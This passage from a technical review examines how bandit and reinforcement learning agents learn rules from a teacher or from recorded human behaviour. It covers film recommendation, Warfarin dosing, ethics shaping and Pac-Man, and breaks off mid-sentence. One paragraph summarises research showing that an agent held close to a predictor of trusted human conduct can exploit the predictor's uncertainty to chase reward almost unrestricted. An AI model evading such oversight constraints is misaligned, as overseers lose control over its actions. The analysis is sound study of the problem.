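Neither theorem limits the number of violations. An agent that offers the thriller every evening has zero regret under the comparison in Theorem 1. The benchmark in the counterexample to Theorem 2 breaks the rule in every round, so an agent with low regret would have to break it too.

A corrected Theorem 2 could provide a limit for reward weights below 0.5. Suppose agent and benchmark share such a weight, some arm is always allowed, and regret $R_\sigma(T)$ counts the loss in the true weighted score. The best allowed arm scores at least $1-\sigma$ and a forbidden arm at most $\sigma$, so each violation costs at least $1-2\sigma$. It follows that

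$$E(T)\le\frac{R_\sigma(T)}{1-2\sigma}.$$

With a weight of 0.25 the agent can commit at most two violations for each unit of regret, and with a weight of 0.45 at most ten. For a fixed amount of teaching, however, the limit on total violations would still grow in proportion to $T$, because the agent's errors about what is permitted stay the same in every round. An agent that observes a cost after each action can keep correcting its estimates, which makes stronger guarantees possible.

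## Film recommendation and Warfarin dosing

Neither theorem limits the number of violations, so only experiments can show whether the agent follows the rules it has learned. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran two, one on film ratings and one on doses of Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The film ratings and patient records are real, but the researchers invented the rules and used a program as the teacher.

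### How the film test works

MovieLens is a public collection of 20 million ratings that 138,000 people gave to 27,000 films. The researchers kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. Even these users had not rated every film, so the researchers filled the gaps with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. This gave the simulation a reward for every pair of user and film.

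To create the rules, the researchers randomly assigned each user to one of seven age bands, from 12–17 to 65 and over, in the proportions of the US census. They drew up a table of the seven age bands by ten genres, with a 1 where people of that age may see that genre and a 0 where they may not. A single forbidden genre rules out a film, so if 12–17-year-olds may not see horror, they may not see horror comedies either. The teacher answered questions about 200 films, and the agent later had to recommend different ones, so it could not rely on memorising the answers.

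Oddly, the users are the arms and the films are the contexts. In each round a film arrives, described only by its genres, and the agent picks which of the 100 users to recommend it to. This is the reverse of the parent's problem, and it matters for two reasons. The agent never sees anyone's age and learns separate permission weights for each user, so answers about one teenager do not help it with another. It can also obey a rule by sending the film to somebody else, whereas a child's own recommender has to find another film for the same child. An agent that never recommended anything to teenagers would therefore break none of their rules and might lose very little reward.

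### Violations and regret in the film test

Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the figures are averages over five runs with different teaching films. Regret is the average reward lost per round compared with the best choice for each film. The table shows the results after 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples.

| Agent | Average regret | Violations | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0.229 | 0 | 0% |
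| Reward weight 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0% |
| Reward weight 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| Reward weight 0.5 | 0.193 | 212.0 | 0.4% |
| Reward weight 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,416.6 | 4.8% |
| Reward weight 1 | 0.181 | 27,654.2 | 55% |

The agent that followed only reward broke the rules in more than half of all rounds. Because the researchers assigned ages at random, a user's ratings are unrelated to what that user is allowed to see. The invented table therefore probably forbade about half of all pairings.

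With a weight of 0.75, the agent had the same regret as the reward-only agent and less than a tenth of its violations. The reward-only agent's 25,000 or so extra violations brought no measurable gain because, with 100 users to choose from, there was usually a permitted one who would like the film about as much. Even the reward-only agent lost 0.181 per round, so most of the regret did not come from the rules. The agents knew only a film's genres, so they could not tell which of two dramas a user would prefer.

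### How a mask can lose more reward

Three of the learning agents with some weight on the rules had lower regret than the mask, which is surprising because the mask uses the true rules. Balakrishnan and colleagues single out the agent with a weight of 0.25, saying it made no errors and outperformed the mask. Their table lists 4.6 violations for it, which is still fewer than one in 10,000 rounds. But its regret is only 0.007 lower than the mask's. The mask doesn't use the teaching examples, yet its regret ranges from 0.207 to 0.229 across the ten combinations of teaching method and number of examples, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The mask had the lower regret in the other nine combinations.

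The result for a weight of 0.5 is harder to dismiss. Its regret was 0.036 lower than the mask's, and its 212 violations cannot explain the difference. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so replacing all 212 forbidden choices with permitted ones would reduce the total reward by at most 212 over 50,000 rounds, or 0.004 per round. An agent that broke no rule could therefore have had a regret below 0.198. At least 0.03 of the mask's regret must have come from something other than the rules.

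The likely source is exploration. The mask is given the rules but has to learn the ratings, so it has to try all the permitted users to learn what each one likes. The weighted agent's permission estimates differ slightly between users who are all equally permitted. These differences are errors, but they lead the agent to concentrate on fewer users, whose tastes it then learns sooner.

Suppose two permitted users would rate a certain kind of film 0.8 and 0.5. If the agent using the mask sends ten such films to each user while it is learning, it loses 3 points. If the other agent sends 18 to the first user and two to the second because of an accidental difference in permission, it loses 0.6. Neither agent has broken a rule. The second agent's smaller loss is due to luck rather than its method, since it would have lost 5.4 if the error had favoured the second user. With 75,000 examples chosen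 by Thompson sampling, the agent with a weight of 0.5 did worse than the mask, at 0.235 against 0.213.

### Random questions beat Thompson sampling

The researchers had expected Thompson sampling to be a good way to choose questions for the teacher, and they call the success of random questions surprising. The table gives violations in the film test for the two lowest reward weights.

| Teaching examples | Weight 0, random | Weight 0, Thompson | Weight 0.25, random | Weight 0.25, Thompson |
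|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 177.2 | 787.4 | 258.4 | 572.0 |
| 10,000 | 32.2 | 296.0 | 31.2 | 231.8 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 322.2 | 6.6 | 348.6 |
| 75,000 | 0.2 | 224.2 | 5.8 | 180.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 489.0 | 4.6 | 542.4 |

These differences are much larger than the noise. The reward-only agent ignores the teacher, so its violations show how much two sets of runs can differ for other reasons. It averaged about 23,300 violations in the runs with Thompson teaching and 26,900 in those with random teaching, a difference of 15%. With 10,000 examples and a weight of 0, Thompson teaching led to nine times as many violations as random teaching, and the ratio grew with more examples because only random teaching kept improving.

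Balakrishnan and colleagues don't explain this, but the likely reason is that Thompson sampling neglects the users it expects the teacher to refuse. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) gives the example of an arm that has a 95% probability of being the best. Thompson sampling then tries the other arms in only about one round in 20, so it takes a long time to become more certain which arm is best.

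Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study learning that has a separate test phase, as when a company tests formulas for a cosmetic cream. The quality of the final product matters, and a poor formula does little harm in the laboratory. They prove that the lower the guaranteed limit on the reward a method loses while exploring, the worse its final choice can be. If a method samples all arms equally, the expected loss from its final choice shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. If it keeps losses during exploration as low as possible, the expected loss from its final choice can shrink only polynomially, which is much slower. They add that methods of the second kind can still do better when there are few or moderately many trials. Random questions are therefore not always the best choice when a parent will answer only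 a limited number.

In the film test, switching from teaching to use probably makes things worse, because the agent's permission beliefs then stop narrowing. With $v=1$, if the agent has asked about a forbidden user only four times, then in about 1.3% of rounds, or about 630 in 50,000, that user would still get a higher permission draw than a user who is almost certainly permitted. If the agent had asked 20 times, the expected number of such rounds would be about 0.1.

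Pairing 100 users with 200 teaching films gives only 20,000 possible questions, so 100,000 random questions cover each pairing five times on average. A consistent teacher gives the same answer every time. The repeated questions still help this agent because they narrow its draws, but a designer could get much the same effect without taking more of the teacher's time by using a smaller $v$ or by using the best guesses instead of random draws.

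### Warfarin and the rule against prescribing

Warfarin is difficult to dose because the right amount varies up to tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to internal bleeding. Bastani and Bayati (2015) explain in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* that doctors usually start everyone on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over several weeks. The records therefore show which dose each patient eventually needed, so researchers can check whether any dose an agent picks would have been right. Most medical records do not allow this, because they show only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

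The public dataset that Bastani and Bayati use gives the right dose for 5,528 patients. The right dose was low (under 3 mg a day) for 33% of them, medium for 54% and high (over 7 mg) for 13%. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't name their dataset, but it appears to be the same one. Their context has 39 features, including age, sex and other drugs the patient takes. The arms are the three doses, and the agent earns a reward for choosing the right one.

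To create a rule, the researchers gave patients two additional features at random. They specified that Warfarin would greatly reduce the quality of life of anyone with both, and they added a "no dose" arm for these protected patients. Withholding the drug never earns a reward, so obeying the rule always means giving up a possible reward, unlike in the film test, where the agent could usually find another user.

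The table shows the results over 20,000 rounds after 50,000 teaching examples.

| Agent | Regret, random teaching | Violations, random teaching | Regret, Thompson teaching | Violations, Thompson teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0.527 | 0 | 0.528 | 0 |
| Reward weight 0 | 0.732 | 135.8 | 0.759 | 92.8 |
| Reward weight 0.25 | 0.523 | 182.8 | 0.522 | 2,704.8 |
| Reward weight 0.5 | 0.393 | 4,173.4 | 0.380 | 4,940.8 |
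| Reward weight 0.75 | 0.368 | 4,988.8 | 0.368 | 5,049.4 |
| Reward weight 1 | 0.370 | 5,110.8 | 0.368 | 5,141.6 |

If a correct dose earns a reward of 1 and any other dose earns 0, regret is the share of patients who do not get the dose recorded as correct. The reward-only agent was wrong for about 37% of patients. This is respectable, since giving everyone the medium dose would be wrong for 46%, and the best learning method that Bastani and Bayati tested was wrong for about 35%.

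### Counting the Warfarin violations

Balakrishnan and colleagues report in their text that the agent with a weight of 0.25 made 1,500 mistakes in 20,000 trials, or about 75 per 1,000, against "nearly 20,000" for all the other agents. The second number cannot be right. If each of the two random features occurs in half the patients, a quarter of patients have both, so the rule can be broken in only about 5,000 rounds. The reward-only agent had about 5,100 violations, so it prescribed Warfarin to practically every protected patient. "Nearly 20,000" should presumably have been "about 5,000", and even that would be wrong for the agent with a weight of 0, which had fewer than 200 violations.

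The mask's regret confirms the estimate that a quarter of patients are protected. The mask gives these patients nothing, so it earns no reward from them. If it is wrong about 37% of the rest, its regret should be $0.25+0.75\times0.37$, or about 0.53. The reported values lie between 0.525 and 0.528.

The researchers attribute the figure of 75 violations per 1,000 rounds to the agent with 50,000 teaching examples, but their table gives that agent 2,705 violations, or 135 per 1,000. The figure instead matches the agent with 5,000 examples, which had 1,488 violations. Dividing by all rounds also makes the rate look low, because no rule applied to three quarters of the patients. The agent prescribed the drug to about 30% of protected patients after 5,000 examples and more than half after 50,000.

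The researchers also point out that this agent's regret is on par with the mask's, but that is not reassuring, because violations earn reward in this test. If the agent had dosed the patients outside the rule as well as the mask did, its 2,705 violations would have lowered its regret to about 0.44. Its actual regret was 0.522, so it must have dosed them considerably worse.

Random teaching produced a much better result, which the researchers do not mention in their text. With 50,000 examples and a weight of 0.25, the agent had slightly lower regret than the mask and committed 183 violations, or 9 per 1,000 rounds, affecting fewer than 4% of protected patients.

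### Why more teaching made things worse

Balakrishnan and colleagues compare the two teaching methods on Warfarin and conclude that both work well, with a very small edge for Thompson sampling at a weight of 0. At a weight of 0.25, however, Thompson sampling leads to far more violations than random teaching. As the number of examples it chooses rises from 5,000 to 100,000, violations go from 1,488 to 765, 2,705, 4,752 and finally 4,714, while with random teaching they stay between 164 and 211. After 100,000 examples chosen by Thompson sampling, the agent with a weight of 0.25 treats protected patients almost as if there were no rule, although the same agent with a weight of 0 breaks the rule only 86 times.

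This is probably because, with a weight of 0, the agent only has to rank "no dose" above the three doses for protected patients, so even a tiny difference in estimated permission is enough. With a weight of 0.25, the difference must also be large enough to outweigh the reward.

A weighted sum cannot exactly match a rule that depends on two features together, as with the parent's rule about siblings and school nights. If the teacher answers equally often about all four combinations, the best fit assigns a permission of 0.25 instead of 0 to a dose for a protected patient. The researchers do not specify whether the teacher accepts "no dose" for everybody or only for protected patients. If only for protected patients, the fitted permission of "no dose" for them is 0.75, which is 0.5 higher than that of a dose.

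This version of the rule explains several of the results. With a weight of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 prevents violations only for patients for whom the dose's expected reward is below 0.5. The agent's doses are right about 63% of the time, so it should break the rule for most patients the rule covers, and it did so for about 80%. With a weight of 0.25, the expected reward would have to exceed 1.5 to outweigh the lead, which is impossible, so only the randomness of the draws can cause violations. With a weight of 0, for patients outside the rule, the agent should choose among the three doses without regard to reward. Guessing would give a regret of 0.75, and the reported values lie between 0.73 and 0.79.

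Thompson sampling makes the queries to the teacher unbalanced. It soon stops querying doses for protected patients, because the teacher refuses them, and it rarely queries withholding the drug from other patients. It keeps querying doses for patients who may have them, so the fit increasingly reflects those answers. The next table, which omits the random draws and the other patient features, shows how the lead of "no dose" for protected patients shrinks as queries about forbidden choices become rarer.

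| Questions per forbidden combination, relative to allowed ones | Permission of a dose | Permission of "no dose" | Lead of "no dose" | Expected reward that overrides the rule at weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 (impossible) |
| One tenth | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One hundredth | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

"No dose" still ranks first in every row, so an agent with a weight of 0 obeys the rule. But when the agent asks about forbidden choices a hundred times less often, an expected reward of 0.08 is enough to override the rule at a weight of 0.25. As teaching by Thompson sampling continues, a smaller share of the questions are about forbidden choices, which would explain why violations increased. Replacing the weighted sum with a cut-off at 0.5 would not help in the last two rows, because the agent would treat the dose as permitted.

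In *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024) analyse the general problem of a learner that gathers data while pursuing one goal and then uses it to choose a policy for another. They show that the usual trade-off becomes stricter when the goal changes, because the second task may depend on arms that the learner had good reason to avoid in the first. If regret in the first task grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to $\sqrt N$ over $N$ rounds, the loss from the final policy shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ under pure exploration. For 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, these rates give losses of 0.1 and 0.01. The constrained agent's goal changes in a similar way, from winning the teacher's approval to balancing approval against reward.

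Xu and colleagues recommend additional random exploration in the first task, but there are more selective remedies. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes a variant of Thompson sampling that draws repeatedly until two different arms have ranked first, then tosses a coin to choose between them. For a protected patient, the runner-up to "no dose" would be one of the doses, so the agent would keep exploring choices that ordinary Thompson sampling neglects.

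An agent could also choose which patients to ask about. In *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) select the context and arm together, to reduce the uncertainty that matters most for the cases the policy is expected to face. They prove that this can lower the bound on the final policy's loss by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$ in favourable problems, where $d$ is the number of features. In tests on Warfarin dosing and joke recommendation, the method found a good policy with fewer samples than its competitors. It requires at least a rough estimate of how common each kind of case is, which a hospital would probably have. Their method learns rewards, but the constrained agent fits permissions in the same way, so the method should work for permissions too.

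### Invented rules and simulated teachers

An invented rule is useful because the researchers know the right answer for every possible choice. Counting violations of real parents' rules in the film test would have required judgements on 100,000 pairings of users and films. The simulations show that the agent can recover a hidden rule from yes-or-no answers and apply it to new cases, at least when it asks questions at random and the reward weight is low.

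This is weaker evidence about real parents, because the film rule depends only on genres and the agent sees all of them. A parent might forbid one action film as too violent but allow another, and an agent that knows only their genres would have to treat both alike. The 4.6 violations in 50,000 rounds therefore show how well the method works when the context contains everything the rule depends on, but not how often that is true of people's actual rules.

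The simulated teacher also answers an unusually large number of questions. The smallest film test used 5,000 answers, or 50 per user, and the largest used 1,000 per user about only 200 different films. A parent setting up an account might tolerate 50 questions, but a doctor judging 5,000 Warfarin cases would review almost as many patients as the public dataset contains. Human teachers would also contradict themselves occasionally, and neither test included wrong answers.

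Assigning ages and medical features at random removes another difficulty. In the film test, a "teenager" may be a middle-aged film enthusiast whom the researchers randomly placed in the 12–17 band. Real rules often exist because people want what the rules forbid, so taste and permission may conflict much more than they do under random assignment. The researchers name the relation between rules and rewards as a subject for further work, and their two tests already show how much it matters. A weight of 0.5 led to violations in 0.4% of rounds in the film test, but for most protected patients in the Warfarin test.

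Apart from the mask with the true rules, the researchers also compared only versions of their own method. They did not test an agent that learns permissions from the same answers and then removes every arm whose permission is below a cut-off. After random teaching on Warfarin, such an agent might have obeyed the rule without anyone choosing a reward weight, since the fitted permission of a dose is about 0.25 for protected patients and at least 0.75 for everyone else.

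### The 2018 demonstration

Before publishing the fuller tests, Balakrishnan and colleagues presented an interactive version of the film recommender at an artificial intelligence conference in Stockholm in July 2018. It used the 1,000 most active users and again took 200 films for teaching. Visitors could add examples of suitable and unsuitable films, change the reward weight and see how the recommendations changed. For each film, the screen highlighted the genres that contributed most to the expected reward or the learned rule. These genres are easy to identify when the estimates are weighted sums, and showing them can help a parent notice that the agent has learned the wrong rule, such as avoiding horror when the parent objected to violence.

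Francesca Rossi, who led the work, told VentureBeat that the team had also tried teaching with priorities instead of yes-or-no answers. The published description of the demonstration contains no measurements of how well it worked for visitors. The parent in that description answers "a few queries", far fewer than the thousands of answers in the later experiments.

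## Taking common human conduct as the rule

Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling needed thousands of answers from a teacher, whereas recordings of ordinary people are easy to collect. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances, whatever they are trying to do. Their method treats an action as wrong if hardly anyone takes it in a given situation, and as something the agent should do if almost everyone takes it. The designer of a supermarket robot could then program only the shopping, and the robot would learn from records of people walking around a commercial district to help lost children and not to push into queues.

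The people in the records do not have to be doing the robot's task. Wu and Lin want them to have many different goals, because people with the same goal tend to share behaviour that has nothing to do with ethics.

### From recorded actions to a reward

The method, called ethics shaping, adds a term $H(s,a)$ to the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent runs SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates each action's total future reward in each state. Wu and Lin convert these estimates into probabilities $P_Q(a\mid s)$, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimates. They then compare these probabilities with a human policy $P_H(a\mid s)$ that summarises the recordings.

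The formula for the human policy comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, who designed it for a person who watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong":

$$P_H(a\mid s)\propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}} .$$

Here $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of "right" labels for the action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and $C$ is the probability that a label is correct. Griffith and colleagues assume the person has exactly one best action in mind for each state. Wu and Lin count every recorded action as a "right" label. They have no "wrong" labels, so they subtract each state's average count from the count of every action in that state.

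This subtraction makes no difference once the probabilities add up to 1. If people took action $a$ in a state $n_a$ times and action $b$ $n_b$ times, then

$$\frac{P_H(a\mid s)}{P_H(b\mid s)}=\Bigl(\frac{C}{1-C}\Bigr)^{n_a-n_b}.$$

Wu and Lin set $C$ to 0.95, so each additional person who chooses an action makes it 19 times as probable relative to the others. The added term is

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if } P_Q(a\mid s)>P_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q(a\mid s)<P_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

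where $D=\sum_a P_Q(a\mid s)\ln\frac{P_Q(a\mid s)}{P_H(a\mid s)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's policy is from the human one. It is zero when they agree. The agent pays a penalty for an action that it favours more than people do and that people almost never take. It earns a bonus for an action that it favours less than people do and that people almost always take. Everything in between is left to the task reward.

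The designer has to choose five numbers: the confidence $C$, a threshold $\tau_n$ close to zero, a high threshold $\tau_p$, and the weights $c_n$ and $c_p$ for penalties and bonuses.

### Three simulated tasks

Wu and Lin compared SARSA with and without the added term on three tasks.

| Task | Task reward | Rule in the simulated human data | Effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | 20 for reaching the milk, −1 for any other step | Do not step on quiet babies; comfort crying ones nearby | Fewer babies hurt and more comforted; little effect on learning speed |
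| Driving and Avoiding | −20 for a collision, 0.5 for driving straight | Avoid injured cats first, then other cars | Significantly fewer cats hit; no significant difference in reward or collisions |
| Driving and Rescuing | Same | Pick up elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic | Significantly more people rescued; slightly lower reward, little difference in collisions |

They present the results as learning curves, averaged over 150 or 1,000 runs, and give no final counts.

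In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, while moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. With ethics shaping, the robot comforted more babies than the simulated people had. Those people walked at random and helped only the crying babies they came across. The robot learned routes past several crying babies because SARSA passes the value of a bonus back to the moves that led to it.

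In the driving tasks, the car can keep straight or move into a neighbouring lane. It has to steer away from a cat but drive through a person's position to rescue them. The method can therefore teach duties as well as prohibitions. The film recommender's teacher could not teach duties, because a yes meant only that a film was allowed.

The recordings in all three tasks were synthetic. In Grab a Milk, a program generated random walks that obeyed each rule with probability 0.95. The walkers had no destination and therefore no habits, so the rules were the only systematic pattern in the data. The task can show that the method finds a rule most people follow, but not that it can tell a rule from a habit.

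Even random walks can produce false constraints. If 100 walkers leave a square with no babies nearby, each of the four moves should occur about 25 times, but differences of several are normal. A lead of just two makes one move 361 times as probable as the next, so the method may have penalised many harmless moves. Wu and Lin did not count such errors, which would probably be hard to detect in this task because 48,620 different routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps.

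### Habit and obligation

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a common distinction between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what people ought to do. In its example, a child who sees her sister share a toy has evidence of a descriptive norm, and their mother's praise is evidence of an injunctive one. International lawyers draw a similar distinction. Under the United Nations International Law Commission's draft conclusions on customary law, a practice counts as customary law only if states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which distinguishes it from "mere usage or habit".

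Ethics shaping has only the first kind of evidence. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) object to it on this basis in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. They argue that because the method counts actions state by state and does not look for the smallest set of constraints that would explain the behaviour, it is likely to find many constraints that are not real. They do not test this claim, and they are proposing a rival method, but a small example supports them.

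Two corridors lead from a hospital entrance to the canteen. The left one takes 10 steps and the right one 14, and people may use either. At lunchtime everyone goes left. A delivery robot, which loses a point for every step, has to reach a storeroom in the right corridor. The storeroom is 4 steps from the entrance if the robot goes right, or 20 if it goes left and through the canteen. Suppose both weights are 1, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.99, and the robot is still equally likely to go either way. The table counts only the term added at the entrance.

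| People recorded, all going left | Human policy's probability of going right | Size of added term | Total for right | Total for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 362 | 2.3 | −6.3 | −17.7 |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 6.7 | −10.7 | −13.3 |
| 6 | 1 in 47 million | 8.1 | −12.1 | −11.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 6 trillion | 14.0 | −18.0 | −6.0 |

After six recordings, the robot makes a 16-step detour to obey a rule that does not exist. Each additional person adds about 1.5 points to the penalty, so its size depends on how much data the designer collected rather than on how much harm the action does. Methods that first account for the task reward avoid this mistake, because the walkers' preference for a short route already explains why they went left.

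Wu and Lin's safeguard is to record people with different goals, some of whom would go right, but with their formula this helps only if almost equal numbers go each way. If 52 people go left and 48 go right, the human policy makes left about 130,000 times as probable, and the robot is still penalised for going right. The formula treats the 100 choices as evidence of which single corridor is best, but the best corridor depends on a person's destination. Griffith and colleagues had to ensure that there was a single best action even in simple games, so where several moves were equally good, they deducted 10 points from all but one. Replacing the formula with the share of people who took each action would solve the problem for the 48 people who went right, but not for a corridor that nobody used.

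The opposite error occurs when most people break a rule. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 42% of cars on 30 mph roads exceeded the limit during the day in 2024, and 56% did at night. If an agent learned from 100 typical drivers in each period and could only keep to the limit or exceed it, the learned constraint would penalise it for speeding by day and for keeping to the limit at night. These figures come from free-flowing sites without cameras or sharp bends, and the Department expects less speeding across the whole network.

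People working out an unfamiliar rule consider more than how often others do something. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 participants in the United States about scenes such as a diner leaving a tray on a restaurant table. Seeing this made participants less confident that diners were expected to return their trays, but their confidence rose if a bystander asked the diner to take the tray back. Tan and Ong also tested several models of these judgements. The predictions of models that explained behaviour by both norms and desires had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with the participants' answers. For a model with norms alone, the correlations were only 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for littering, perhaps partly because participants also had to judge desires. Ethics shaping likewise leaves out what the recorded people wanted, and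 its records of states and actions do not show whether anybody objected.

### Settings and states

Glazier and colleagues also object that a designer has to tune the thresholds and penalties by hand, which requires detailed knowledge of the task and the desired behaviour. Wu and Lin do not report their thresholds or weights, and give the best results from different weights and learning settings.

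The choice of $C$ matters just as much. With a value of 0.55 instead of 0.95, the right corridor would still have a probability of 12% after ten people went left, well above the threshold, so the robot would receive no penalty. But it would take 23 recordings without an exception to detect a real prohibition. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested policy shaping in a small Pac-Man game with simulated trainers of varying reliability, and found that a wrong value of $C$ severely reduced performance. Estimating each trainer's reliability from the data worked better than fixing $C$ at 0.8. With a similar estimate, the designer of an ethics shaping agent might have to choose only four settings instead of five.

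Other methods that learn from watching people or programs are also less reliable with small samples. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), an agent infers rules by observing how others travel through a network, and it infers false obligations when it has seen only a few journeys.

Glazier and colleagues also criticise ethics shaping because it can learn constraints only on actions. In Grab a Milk, the state is just the robot's position, so the robot learns, for instance, not to move east from one particular square, rather than to avoid quiet babies in general. If the baby moves, the penalty stays where it was. This is less of a problem in the driving tasks, because their states include the distances to the nearest car and cat in each lane.

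### What counting has in its favour

Ethics shaping needs no teacher, and the recordings of human behaviour it uses may already exist. It also needs no model of the environment, because the designer only counts actions and SARSA learns from experience. The method of Glazier and colleagues requires the transition probabilities, the task reward and demonstrations from people acting under that reward. A designer who has footage of a busy street but no demonstrations of the robot's task could use ethics shaping but not Glazier and colleagues' method.

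The method changes only the reward, so it works with most reinforcement learning algorithms. Wu and Lin also suggest keeping only the most recent recordings for each state, so that a rule lapses when people stop following it.

Later researchers have used a similar comparison with real human data. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), simulated cars learn from a reward and from a penalty for departing from a policy trained on recorded human driving. The penalty applies to every difference from that policy, not only actions people almost never or almost always take. It has a single weight and no thresholds, but it is not designed to separate ethical conduct from driving style.

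Neither approach offers much protection in situations the recordings don't cover. In a square that no one has visited, ethics shaping gives each of four moves a probability of 25%, which lies between the thresholds, so the added term is zero. The problem remains even with a more sophisticated model of human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that must stay close to a model that predicts what trusted people would do. Developers impose this kind of constraint when they train language models by reinforcement learning. In a new situation, a predictor that allows for its own uncertainty cannot rule out actions those people would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this to pursue its reward almost without restriction while remaining close to the predictor.

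They propose instead an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A designer could similarly combine ethics shaping with a teacher, who would be asked about situations missing from the recordings and about each prohibition inferred from the counts. This would require far fewer answers than teaching every rule. For example, a hospital porter could correct the robot's mistake about the right corridor by answering yes to one question.

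## Pac-Man and the choice between two policies

Ethics shaping adds the rule to the task reward and trains a single policy, so an observer can't tell whether a particular move serves the task or the rule. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) instead have the agent learn one policy that seeks reward and another that respects the constraints. At every step, an orchestrator chooses which policy to follow. The team includes three of the film recommender's designers, and the orchestrator, like the recommender, is a contextual bandit, but its arms are policies instead of films.

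### A game with a hidden rule

The researchers tested the system on Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 more for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step. Colliding with one of the two ghosts ends the game and deducts 500 points. The maze contains two capsules. For 40 frames after Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the centre and becomes dangerous again, so a player can eat at most four in a game. The score cannot exceed 2,170, or 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts.

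The hidden rule is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Eating them earns points, so the reward conflicts with the rule, as in the example of the child's film ratings. The agent is not given the rule, only 100 demonstrations by a player who follows it. Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred human players but used a program. They trained it on the game's points with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error.

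### From demonstrations to a reward

The researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to these games. They describe each step by four numbers, $\phi$, which record the dots eaten, whether Pac-Man won, the ghosts eaten and whether Pac-Man lost. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. The program first measures how much of each the demonstrations contain on average,

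$$\hat\mu_E=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\phi\bigl(s^{(i)}_t,a^{(i)}_t,s^{(i)}_{t+1}\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of demonstrations and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It then looks for weights under which the best policy would produce similar averages. The method, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, returns several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one after inspecting the play that each leads to.

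The method tolerates mistakes because it averages over whole games. A random move that eats a ghost raises the average only slightly, whereas ethics shaping is very sensitive to single recordings.

The researchers rescaled the learned weights to roughly the same overall size as the game's own weights. The table uses an exact rescaling, so the absolute values in each column add up to about 1,210. As a check, they also applied the method to 100 games played by the reward-seeking policy, which eats ghosts freely.

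| Event | Points in the game | Learned from reward-seeking play | Learned from the constrained demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −225 |

The method clearly found the rule, since the ghost weight in the last column is large and negative. The exact size of that weight is less informative because, as in the example of the two routes, the demonstrations do not determine how large the penalty should be. In the demonstrator's own reward, the penalty for eating a ghost equalled the reward for 80 to 100 dots, depending on whether the usual 200 points still counted. In the learned reward, it equalled the reward for 342 dots. The check has the same limitation. Its weights differ considerably from the game's points, although the researchers consider that the two lead to almost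 equivalent play.

The designers also made the problem easier by including the number of ghosts eaten among the four features, so the program only had to find the sign and size of that feature's weight. If the demonstrator had avoided blue ghosts but eaten orange ones, no combination of the four features could have expressed the rule.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned weights produces the constraint policy. Over 100 games, it averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total. The reward policy, which learned from the game's points alone, averaged 1,675.86 points, with a high score of 2,144.

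### Choosing a policy at every step

The orchestrator's context consists of a constant 1 and the distance to the nearest edible ghost. At each step it picks one of the two policies by Thompson sampling, plays the move that policy recommends, and updates its belief about that policy. The reward it learns from is

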